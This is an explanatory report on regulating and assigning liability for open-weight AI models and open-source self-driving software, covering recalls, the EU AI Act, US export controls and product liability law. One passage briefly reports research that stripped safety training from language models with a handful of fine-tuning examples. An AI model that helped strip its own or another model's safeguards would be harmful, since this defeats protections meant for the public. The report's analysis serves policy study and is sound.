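Autoware releases software much more often than Apollo. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists six Autoware releases between May and October 2023 among its tested versions. Apollo's main versions 6 to 9 came out in September 2020, December 2021, December 2022 and December 2023. A fix that just missed one of Apollo's main releases could wait about a year for the next, although users can take newer code from the public repository.

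Autoware and Apollo both provide default driving behaviour that a vehicle builder can change. Jung and colleagues counted 14 components for traffic rules in Autoware and nine in Apollo. These counts reflect how the developers divided up the code, so a buyer can learn little from them about which car would drive more safely. Whoever adapts the software has to decide whether the defaults suit the vehicle, the sensors and the local roads.

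Apollo and Autoware also differ in how much they depend on others for middleware, the software that passes data between parts of the stack. Baidu wrote Apollo's middleware and can change it itself. Autoware uses ROS 2, a general robotics system with its own developers, so Autoware's maintainers may need another project to act. In Jung and colleagues' test with data from a high-end sensor, the type of middleware Autoware uses took about 38 milliseconds to deliver a message, in which time a car at 30 metres per second travels more than a metre. Apollo's took less than two millionths of a second, but its method can corrupt data if two programs use the same memory at once without proper coordination.

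### What studies of their faults show

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers repair Apollo and Autoware. The researchers searched 15,099 merged changes, dated up to November 2023, for words such as "fix" and "error". To keep each repair separate, they considered only changes to a single file. Two of them then classified every fix by the bug's cause, its symptoms and the part of the system it affected.

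| | Apollo | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 9,708 | 5,391 |
| Bug fixes in the study | 338 | 993 |
| Fixes as a share of merged changes | 3.5% | 18.4% |

The difference does not mean that Autoware has more faults. Its developers may submit smaller changes or describe them more clearly, and a project that repairs few bugs could be leaving them in place. The most common repairs involved path planning, data flow and configuration. Some kinds of fault recurred, so a company that adopts either stack should expect continuing maintenance.

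Cheng and colleagues ran 37 automated checks for security weaknesses on successive versions of Apollo, Autoware and AirSim, an open simulator from Microsoft, and detected 12 types. Integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for its allotted space and turns into a wrong value, accounted for 59.6% of the findings, and failure to check incoming data for another 16.1%.

Many weaknesses lasted more than six months and appeared in several releases. They tended to occur in code that handles sensor data, where an error could affect what the car detects. The researchers reported some of them to the developers of Apollo and Autoware, but not to AirSim's team, which had not answered developers for over six months. Some of Autoware's weaknesses disappeared because developers of outside libraries had fixed them, so even Autoware's maintainers depended on repairs they did not make.

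Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, scanned openpilot as well, using different tools.

| | Apollo | Autoware Core | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ files scanned | 1,957 | 605 | 432 |
| Possible weaknesses in those files | 604 | 26 | 310 |
| Python files scanned | 314 | 25 | 481 |
| Possible weaknesses in those files | 121 | 9 | 1,179 |
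| Problems found by a further scan of the project's own code | 71 | 7 | 57 |
| Problems found by that scan in outside libraries | 91 | 0 | 1 |

These totals are a poor way to rank the projects by safety, because Autoware Core is only part of Autoware, one category, the handling of unusual conditions, dominates openpilot's Python results, and automated scanners raise false alarms. Apollo's 91 problems in outside libraries are more informative about control, because Baidu may have to wait for other developers to fix them.

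These scans probably would not reveal the fault that NHTSA suspects in openpilot. A program with no overflows can still misjudge a stationary car, so a vehicle maker also has to test how the complete system drives.

### Approval before a car goes on the road

Governments control vehicles partly through rules that apply before sale or use. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the government does not approve each model in advance. These standards can be as specific as requiring a brake pedal. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to drop that requirement for highly automated cars.

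In the European Union and many other places, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Haque and colleagues describe a United Nations regulation, R155, that requires carmakers to have a system for managing cybersecurity risks before they can get this approval. The system has to cover the vehicle's whole life, so the carmaker must keep looking for weaknesses after the first sale.

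Some authorities also control testing. Companies with California permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The DMV also publishes information on cases where a safety driver had to take over.

These powers apply to vehicles and the companies that sell or operate them. Baidu can merge a change into Apollo without asking a vehicle regulator. But a company may need a permit, new tests or an updated approval before it puts the changed software into a robotaxi.

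### Why a carmaker may have to fix code it did not write

A vehicle recall requires the manufacturer to correct a safety defect in vehicles already sold, often by repairing them. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds such a defect must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and provide a free remedy. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall. Manufacturers can often deliver software repairs over the internet, so owners may not have to visit a garage.

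The carmaker's duty covers the whole vehicle it sold, including parts and software from suppliers. The carmaker chose those components, tested them together and has records of which cars contain them. If each supplier were responsible only for its own part, an owner with faulty brakes might first have to find out whether the fault was in a sensor, a chip or the code.

Suppose a carmaker distils a model from Alpamayo and finds that its cars do not slow for parked fire engines. NVIDIA could release a better teacher model, but the cars would keep running the old student model. The carmaker would have to retrain the student or restrict when it may drive, test the change and send it to every affected car. The licence does not oblige NVIDIA to help. If the fault were in NVIDIA's chip or operating system, however, NVIDIA would be an ordinary equipment supplier and could face duties of its own.

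A carmaker usually has a contract that requires a commercial supplier to help with repairs, but it may have no such contract with the volunteers and companies behind an open project. Chen and colleagues note that Apollo had reached mass-production agreements with Ford and Volvo. Agreements like these can specify who will provide fixes. A company that simply downloads Autoware needs its own engineers to repair it or a specialist it can pay.

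This obligation gives carmakers a reason to control open code closely. They can choose a version, test it and refuse later changes until they have checked them. They also need to record which version each car runs so they know which cars to repair.

### What cars add to the control of open models

A language model can be misused with only its weights and a computer, while a driving model also requires a car with suitable sensors and electronic controls. Engineers can enforce limits at the panda or in the steering system that are simple enough to test. A steering angle is easier to measure than whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, which a language model's filter has to detect.

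Physical products also make it easier to find the people affected. NHTSA could estimate the number of comma.ai devices, whereas Meta has no list of everyone who has a copy of a Llama model. A carmaker can usually contact its customers and, in newer cars, update the software directly. A recall is therefore much more likely to replace a dangerous version than a notice on a model's download page is.

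These advantages are weakest for software that owners add themselves. Toyota did not put FrogPilot in the car that crashed in Louisiana, so the fork would be hard to treat as a defect in Toyota's product. NHTSA can require comma.ai to correct a defective device, but an update to official openpilot does not change a fork that someone has already installed. The fork's developers may be volunteers who sell nothing, and the owner may prefer their version because it has fewer restrictions.

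Regulators can also be slow to intervene. NHTSA wrote to comma.ai in 2016, before the company had sold any comma one devices, but it opened the 2026 investigation seven months after the Louisiana crash. By then, openpilot and its forks were already in use on public roads.

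## What governments can require of sponsors

A government has most of its power over an open model before the sponsor uploads it, because nobody tracks who holds the weights the way carmakers track who owns their cars. Before the upload, officials can demand tests, ask for access or forbid publication, and only one company has to obey. Afterwards, they have to deal with everyone who holds a copy, or with the businesses those people rely on.

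| Power | Who has to act | Does it still work once people have copied the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing or early access before release | The sponsor | No, though the results can warn users |
| Ban on publication | The sponsor | Only for its next model |
| Duty to disclose tests and report incidents | The sponsor | Yes |
| Order to withdraw or recall a model | The sponsor | In part. The official page goes, but the copies stay |
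| Order to stop offering a model | Hosts and cloud companies | Yes, within the government's territory |
| Ban on use by public bodies or businesses | Deployers | Yes, for deployers the government can identify |
| Limits on the sale of advanced chips | Chip sellers | In part. Large models are hard to run or retrain without them |

### The European Union's exemption for open models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, give product makers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from the first two requirements. The reasoning is that people who can examine the weights and the published description need less paperwork from the provider.

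To qualify, a sponsor must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines that rule out licences forbidding commercial use or requiring some users to buy a separate licence. Google's Gemma 4 could therefore qualify because it is released under Apache 2.0, but Meta's Muse Spark Open probably could not because its terms limit commercial use.

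The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. The provider of any model in this category must test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights.

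According to its preamble, the Act treats open models this way because being able to inspect a dangerous model does not make it safe and because the rules are harder to enforce after an open release.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or about 9.6 × 10^24 operations. That is just below the threshold, so a sponsor could publish quite a capable model without triggering the presumption.

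### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes a model enough also becomes a provider, with duties that cover the change. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the change uses more than a third of the computation used for the original model. Cursor would easily pass that threshold with Composer 2. Cursor's vice president says the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's.

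Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, with ten examples and at a cost of less than $0.20. They also did the same to Meta's open Llama 2. These models are old, but the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were still enough to remove safeguards. Gomes calls this a blind spot in the regulation, since the most dangerous changes use too little compute to reach the threshold.

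A lower threshold might not help. It would require thousands of hobbyists and small firms to write documentation as providers, while a person who removes safeguards to misuse a model is unlikely to file any. But the current threshold limits whom the Commission can pursue. A volunteer who publishes an uncensored version of a model is not its provider under this test, so the Commission would have to act against the original sponsor, who cannot change the volunteer's copy, or leave the matter to other laws.

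### The Commission's power to order a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

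Restricting a model that is still on the sponsor's own servers is straightforward, but recalling weights that people have downloaded is harder. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as a measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. A sponsor can ask people who have the weights to do any of these things but cannot do them itself. The Commission would presumably have to accept a deleted page and a public warning, which is roughly what LAION did voluntarily.

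The threat of a fine may therefore do more good before publication than after. A sponsor that expects to sell in Europe has reason to run the required tests early, when it can still act on a bad result.

### Early access in the United States

American federal policy relies on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

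The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. Two months later, the White House showed selected companies an unpublished framework that did. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defined a covered model as closed-source and stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The government would therefore get an early look only at closed models, even though open models are the ones that nobody can switch off.

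That may have changed. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. Two months later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models were covered. A sponsor that did not attend the White House meetings cannot easily find out whether officials expect to hear from it.

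### Switching off two hosted models

The government also showed that it can act without anyone's cooperation, at least against a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving access to its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreign employees working in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

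Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models worldwide. On June 26 the department let some trusted partners resume using Mythos 5, and both models were available again on July 1.

The directive's legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that a bill to change this was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

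Whether or not it was legal, the directive worked because one company held the only authorised copies and could shut off access to them. If researchers had found the same weakness in GLM-5.3 a month after Z.ai published the weights, officials could have sent Z.ai a similar directive and Z.ai could have closed its API, but everyone who had downloaded the model would still have had it.

### What export controls can reach

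Another reason export rules are a poor fit for published weights is that they generally do not cover technology that anyone can already obtain. The Biden administration wrote the first controls on model weights in January 2025 and limited them to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the rule did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration later decided not to enforce it.

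A rule like that can perversely require a licence from a company that sends its secret weights to a single foreign customer, but not from a company that releases its weights to the whole world. The government could close the gap by requiring a licence to publish, but would probably face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections in case they do.

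Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are the most obvious chokepoint. ABC News reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers in November 2026. Such rules don't affect weights that people have already downloaded, but they can make it harder to train the next model or to run a very large one for many users.

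Smugglers also get around chip controls. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips in about seven months. DeepSeek trained its R1 model under tight restrictions. These cases show that chip controls do not stop a determined company, but not how much further Chinese companies would have got without them.

Governments can also exert control through hosts and cloud companies. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security. Officials had also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and issuing a warning against their models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October they had not put any Chinese open-weight developer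 on the list in response to allegations of large-scale distillation.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Two states require more of developers than the federal government does, although their laws make developers disclose information rather than seek permission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

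Publishing weights counts as release under the California law, because the law covers making a model available for others to copy or modify. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Neither law lets the state block a model. Their advantage is that disclosure duties continue after release. A sponsor that has lost control of its weights can still tell the public what its tests found and what it knows has gone wrong since. The incident rules are weaker for open models because a sponsor may never hear about harm done with a copy on someone else's computer.

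Congress could also override these laws. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in June 2026 that would temporarily suspend some state AI laws in favour of a federal framework.

### Will Beijing limit open releases?

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so decisions in Beijing may matter more than those in Washington or Brussels. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. The government evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 dangerous enough to stop.

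Webster disputes many observers' view that Xi Jinping settled the question in a July 2026 speech when he called for encouraging open source. Xi's next point was about security and keeping AI controllable, and Chinese policy has paired the two aims for years. Open release has also benefited China by putting Chinese models into products around the world and undercutting the prices of American companies that keep their best models closed.

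Webster doubts that fear of dissent would lead to a clampdown, since Chinese authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. A threat to China's computer networks seems more likely to trigger one. At the time, a joint American and British assessment had rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind.

Eleven days after Webster's article appeared, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which rivalled leading American models at finding software flaws, though not at exploiting them. If Beijing has a limit for cyber capabilities, it seems to be above GLM-5.3's level. It is not publicly known whether officials had any part in Z.ai's two-week delay.

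In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and agents. According to AsiaOne, the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption reflects the same practical limit as the American rules. The simplified licence could matter more, because if it applies to the first publication of a model's weights, officials would have a regular opportunity to refuse, even if they rarely did.

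### The July letter

The American argument over open weights became very public in July 2026, when reports suggested officials might ban businesses from using Chinese models. On July 24, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the following weekend, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter, but Anthropic had not.

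The signatories make an economic argument first. Open weights let a hospital or a small business adapt a capable model without paying to train one from scratch, and a supplier cannot lock in a customer that holds the weights. Their safety argument is that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix faults in a model they can examine. If everyone depended on a few closed models instead, a breach or hidden fault in one could do a lot of damage.

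They also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In response, they propose avoiding "premature restrictions" and tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

These positions are in tension because a government that waits for a model to cause harm will act only after the weights can no longer be taken back. The conflict mostly disappears if a dangerous result in a laboratory test counts as a demonstrated harm, but the signatories do not say whether it does.

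Many signatories have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, and cloud companies rent them out. Closed-model companies also have a financial interest, since they gain from rules that burden open rivals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies warning policymakers about open weights two days before the letter came out. OpenAI signed the letter a few days later, which suggests that the text was general enough to fit quite different policies.

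### The case against state limits

The best argument against limits, like the one against relying on licences, is that law-abiding users would obey them and attackers would not. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the company's response to the letter that banning Chinese open models from American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

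Limits on weights could also push use towards places with less oversight. Just Security published the argument that shutting down American open models would leave the rest of the world to build on Chinese ones. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that much of the world has no alternative. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Governments elsewhere can run a model that someone else has trained, but are unlikely to be able to train their own. However, Gomes's evidence that limits push use elsewhere comes mostly from chip smuggling and from employees using banned AI tools at work. This evidence shows that people evade controls, but it doesn't measure how many would evade a limit on weights.

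Uncertain rules also hurt open developers more than closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that a company that keeps control of its model can comply with licensing or export rules far more easily than one that has given the model away. Governments should therefore allow open release by default, and restrict it only when there is good evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The commentary said in August 2025 that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That claim is much harder to defend after a year in which developers delayed releases because their models had become so good at finding software flaws.

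### The case for them

Supporters of limits, like supporters of staged release, start from the fact that publication is irreversible. This justifies checking the most capable open models before release, but not banning open models in general. Amodei proposes compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

Amodei also disputes the idea that open access naturally favours defenders. In software, a defender can use a model to find and repair a flaw within days, but in biology, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop, produce and distribute. The balance may therefore differ between risks, which is a reason to test each separately.

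MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, responds to the objection that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy argues that safeguards on closed models can fail too, and nobody concludes that developers should leave them out. This answers the objection only partly, since a closed provider can at least watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts. Testing the model with its safeguards already removed, as Tse and colleagues recommend, is a better answer.

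MacCarthy also wants governments to ban models that fail, and thinks such a ban would be easier to enforce than critics suppose. Most people get weights from a host such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these companies. A banned model would still circulate illicitly, but ordinary firms would not use it. This fits what happened to withdrawn models, which became less convenient to get but never disappeared. However, copies would remain on ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese platform, and people intent on using the model for an attack would have the most reason to look there.

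Gomes suggests governing models after release by building checks into chips. A chip could record what it trains or limit large unverified jobs, and an international body could inspect the records. This would restore some control over copied weights, because even a stolen or modified model needs hardware. It would do little about smaller models that run on ordinary computers, or about the many powerful chips already in use without such checks.

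### How far the two sides really disagree

The two sides are closer on testing before release than the July quarrel suggested. AI Frontiers firmly opposes precautionary limits but would accept requiring sponsors to get an outside evaluation, share the findings with a government institute and document their reasons for a release. Amodei opposes a ban on open models as a category. They have not agreed on whether a government should be able to overrule a sponsor that wants to release a model after a bad evaluation.

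Governments have a strong case for blocking a model's release when tests show that it could help cause mass casualties. Only requiring the company to disclose that result would leave the decision with the company, which gains from releasing the model. The case is much weaker for ordinary faults, such as invented facts or poor advice, which users can often correct and which do not justify keeping a model from everyone.

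Even a well-designed veto would bind only sponsors within the government's reach, and a foreign rival could publish an equivalent model soon afterwards. Amodei therefore thinks testing would have to be global, and hopes that China's interest in preventing biological attacks would lead it to take part. MacCarthy would add pressure by making access to the American market depend on passing the tests. That could influence Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad, more than a company that earns little from the people who download its weights.

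## Who is legally liable for harm

The two passengers who died in the Louisiana crash in February 2026 had no contract with comma.ai or with the developers of FrogPilot, the fork their Toyota was reportedly running. A regulator can order repairs or limit what a company does next, but a bereaved family that wants compensation usually has to sue. The result depends on who sues and on what legal grounds.

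| Liability | Who brings the case | Legal basis | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a licensee | A person or company that accepted the licence | Contract | The licensee |
| To an injured stranger | Anyone the product hurts, whether or not they used it | Negligence or product liability | The injured person |
| Regulatory penalty | A public authority | A statute | The state |

One fault can lead to three kinds of liability. If a licensed model gives a hospital the wrong drug doses, the hospital may try to recover its costs from the supplier, a patient may sue for the injury, and an authority may fine whoever broke a safety law. Fines do not compensate the patient. The $21,000 a day in fines that comma.ai risked in 2016 would have gone to the US government, and fines under the EU's AI Act go to public funds.

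### What a licence can disclaim

Under its October 2025 licence, NVIDIA supplied models "as is", with no promise that they worked or were fit for any purpose. It also excluded all liability to the user except where the law required otherwise, and gave deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of such exceptions. Many commercial contracts instead cap the supplier's liability, often at the price of the product.

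A licence clause that excludes liability binds only the parties who agreed to it. A cyclist hit by a delivery robot that runs an NVIDIA model has not agreed to give up any claim. NVIDIA's clause is consistent with this, since it excludes only liability "to You", the licensee.

An indemnity clause required users to cover NVIDIA's losses from any third party's claim related to their use or distribution of the model, its derivatives or its outputs. The clause had no upper limit and no exception for NVIDIA's own mistakes.

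Suppose the cyclist wins $1 million from NVIDIA, and the start-up that built the robot has only $100,000. NVIDIA must pay the cyclist in full. It can then use the licence's indemnity clause to demand $1 million from the start-up, but it will recover at most $100,000 and bear the rest itself. NVIDIA might also have had trouble enforcing the clause, because Delaware law governed the licence and courts there require very clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence.

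NVIDIA kept an indemnity for certain claims in its April 2026 agreement, but OpenMDW-1.1 has none. The licence text that Dolan submitted for approval provides models "as is", excludes the providers' liability for any claim, and makes recipients solely responsible for checking what they receive. Recipients do not promise to reimburse NVIDIA if someone sues it, so NVIDIA gave up a financial protection when it moved its models to OpenMDW.

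comma.ai still asks for an indemnity. The notice that comes with openpilot requires every user to cover the company, its staff and its shareholders for claims that result from the user's use of the software, including legal fees. A private driver could hardly afford to pay for a fatal crash, and a court might refuse to enforce such a term against a consumer.

Injured users who accepted a licence that excludes liability may still be able to claim. British law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. American courts differ on whether to enforce such exclusions, and EU product liability law overrides them.

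### When free software counts as a product in the EU

The main EU law is the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

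Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. A false allegation like the one Gemma generated about Senator Blackburn would not qualify unless it caused medically recognised psychological harm.

The directive expressly lists software as a product. The recitals in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), which precede the rules and explain them, add that software counts whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. They exclude pure information, such as an e-book or "the mere source code of software". A court would probably treat weights as software or a component of it, even if a sponsor argued that they are only a file of numbers, because they determine what a machine does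 once a program loads them.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A corporate sponsor may not qualify for this exemption.

First, NVIDIA's release of Alpamayo may be commercial even though it is free. The directive's definition of commercial supply covers products supplied "in return for payment or free of charge". Under the recitals, posting free software in an open repository does not count as supplying it to the market, unless it is done in the course of a commercial activity. NVIDIA sells products that carmakers can use with Alpamayo, so an injured person would have a good argument that the release was commercial. Volunteers who publish a fork of openpilot and earn nothing from it would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

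Secret training code or a licence clause like NVIDIA's old guardrail rule may also disqualify a model, because the recitals describe free software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it.

When a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects and the volunteer is not.

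### What the directive means by control

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The directive limits this defence for products that remain within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer controls components, updates and modifications that it supplies or makes itself, or that it "authorises or consents to" when they come from someone else. It also controls a product if it can supply updates.

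A manufacturer that still controls a product remains liable for defects that arise after the sale because of its software, a substantial modification, or "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety". The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but if a missing update makes the product unsafe and someone gets hurt, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the product was safe when sold.

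This rule suits a phone or a connected car better than downloaded weights, which a sponsor cannot update on other people's computers. According to the recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if installation was beyond its control, for example because the owner ignored the update. A sponsor that publishes a fix could therefore have a defence even if almost nobody installs the fix. That defence would not help if the model was already defective when released.

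The directive's wording about consent creates a bigger uncertainty. OpenMDW-1.1 permits modification, so a literal reading could place every derivative of Alpamayo within NVIDIA's control. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. A court might well reason similarly about modifications, since general permission to modify is not approval of any particular change. But an open licence gives express permission, which goes further than failing to prohibit a change.

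### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. This liability depends on what the modification did, whereas the test in the AI Act's guidelines is how much computation the modifier used. Gomes therefore assigns product liability for removing a model's safeguards to those who deploy the modified model.

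Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

Careful sponsors now assess what happens when someone removes a model's safeguards, as Tse and colleagues recommend. Under the first test, a company that sells a version without the safeguards could use that assessment to argue that the sponsor foresaw the change, so the modification was not substantial and the company is not the manufacturer. A court could reject this argument, because the recitals put less weight on foresight and treat a change in the risk profile as enough to make a modification substantial.

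A hobbyist who uploads an uncensored model for free probably avoids this liability, because the rule covers only commercial supply. A commercial modifier has a defence if the damage came from a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is easy to show for a replaced car radio but hard for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change behaviour in ways nobody intended.

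Hosts face less legal risk. A distributor is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The same rule applies to an online platform only if it lets consumers buy from traders and leads an average consumer to think that the product comes from the platform or from a trader it controls. Hugging Face shows the uploader's name on every model page, which makes that mistake less likely.

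### Proving that a model was defective

An injured person could rarely explain how a model's billions of weights led to a crash. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely, and the defendant can rebut the presumption. The recitals list machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works internally to benefit from this rule.

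Disclaimers and warnings offer manufacturers little protection. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability towards an injured person, and according to the recitals, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. This could matter for comma.ai, whose defence of openpilot's design depends on the driver paying attention.

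### The start date and national laws

The directive applies to products that companies first supply in the EU, or first put into service there, from 9 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but a correction in May changed this to after 8 December. Older products stay under the previous rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update can bring one under the new directive. NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026, so they count as an older product, but the new directive covers a new car that goes on sale in 2027 with a model distilled from those weights.

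Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven taking early steps and five with no known public progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany has since passed its law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

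These delays matter because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Until a late state passes that law, a person injured there may have to rely on the old law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ slightly. Manufacturers can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. A company that sells neural networks there could be liable for a failure that no known test would have revealed.

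The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so for now those claims depend on each country's general law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

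### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American liability law comes mostly from the states, so the same crash can lead to different legal outcomes in Florida and California. A person who sues a company for negligence has to show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that the failure caused the injury.

A well-known test for negligence compares the cost of a precaution, B, with the expected harm it would prevent. If the precaution lowers the probability of an accident by P, and the accident would cause a loss of L, skipping the precaution is negligent when B < P × L. Suppose a sponsor could spend $300,000 on a safety evaluation that would lower the chance of a $200 million accident by half a percentage point. The evaluation would prevent $1 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. Nobody knows the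 real probabilities this precisely, and juries usually ask what a reasonable company would have done.

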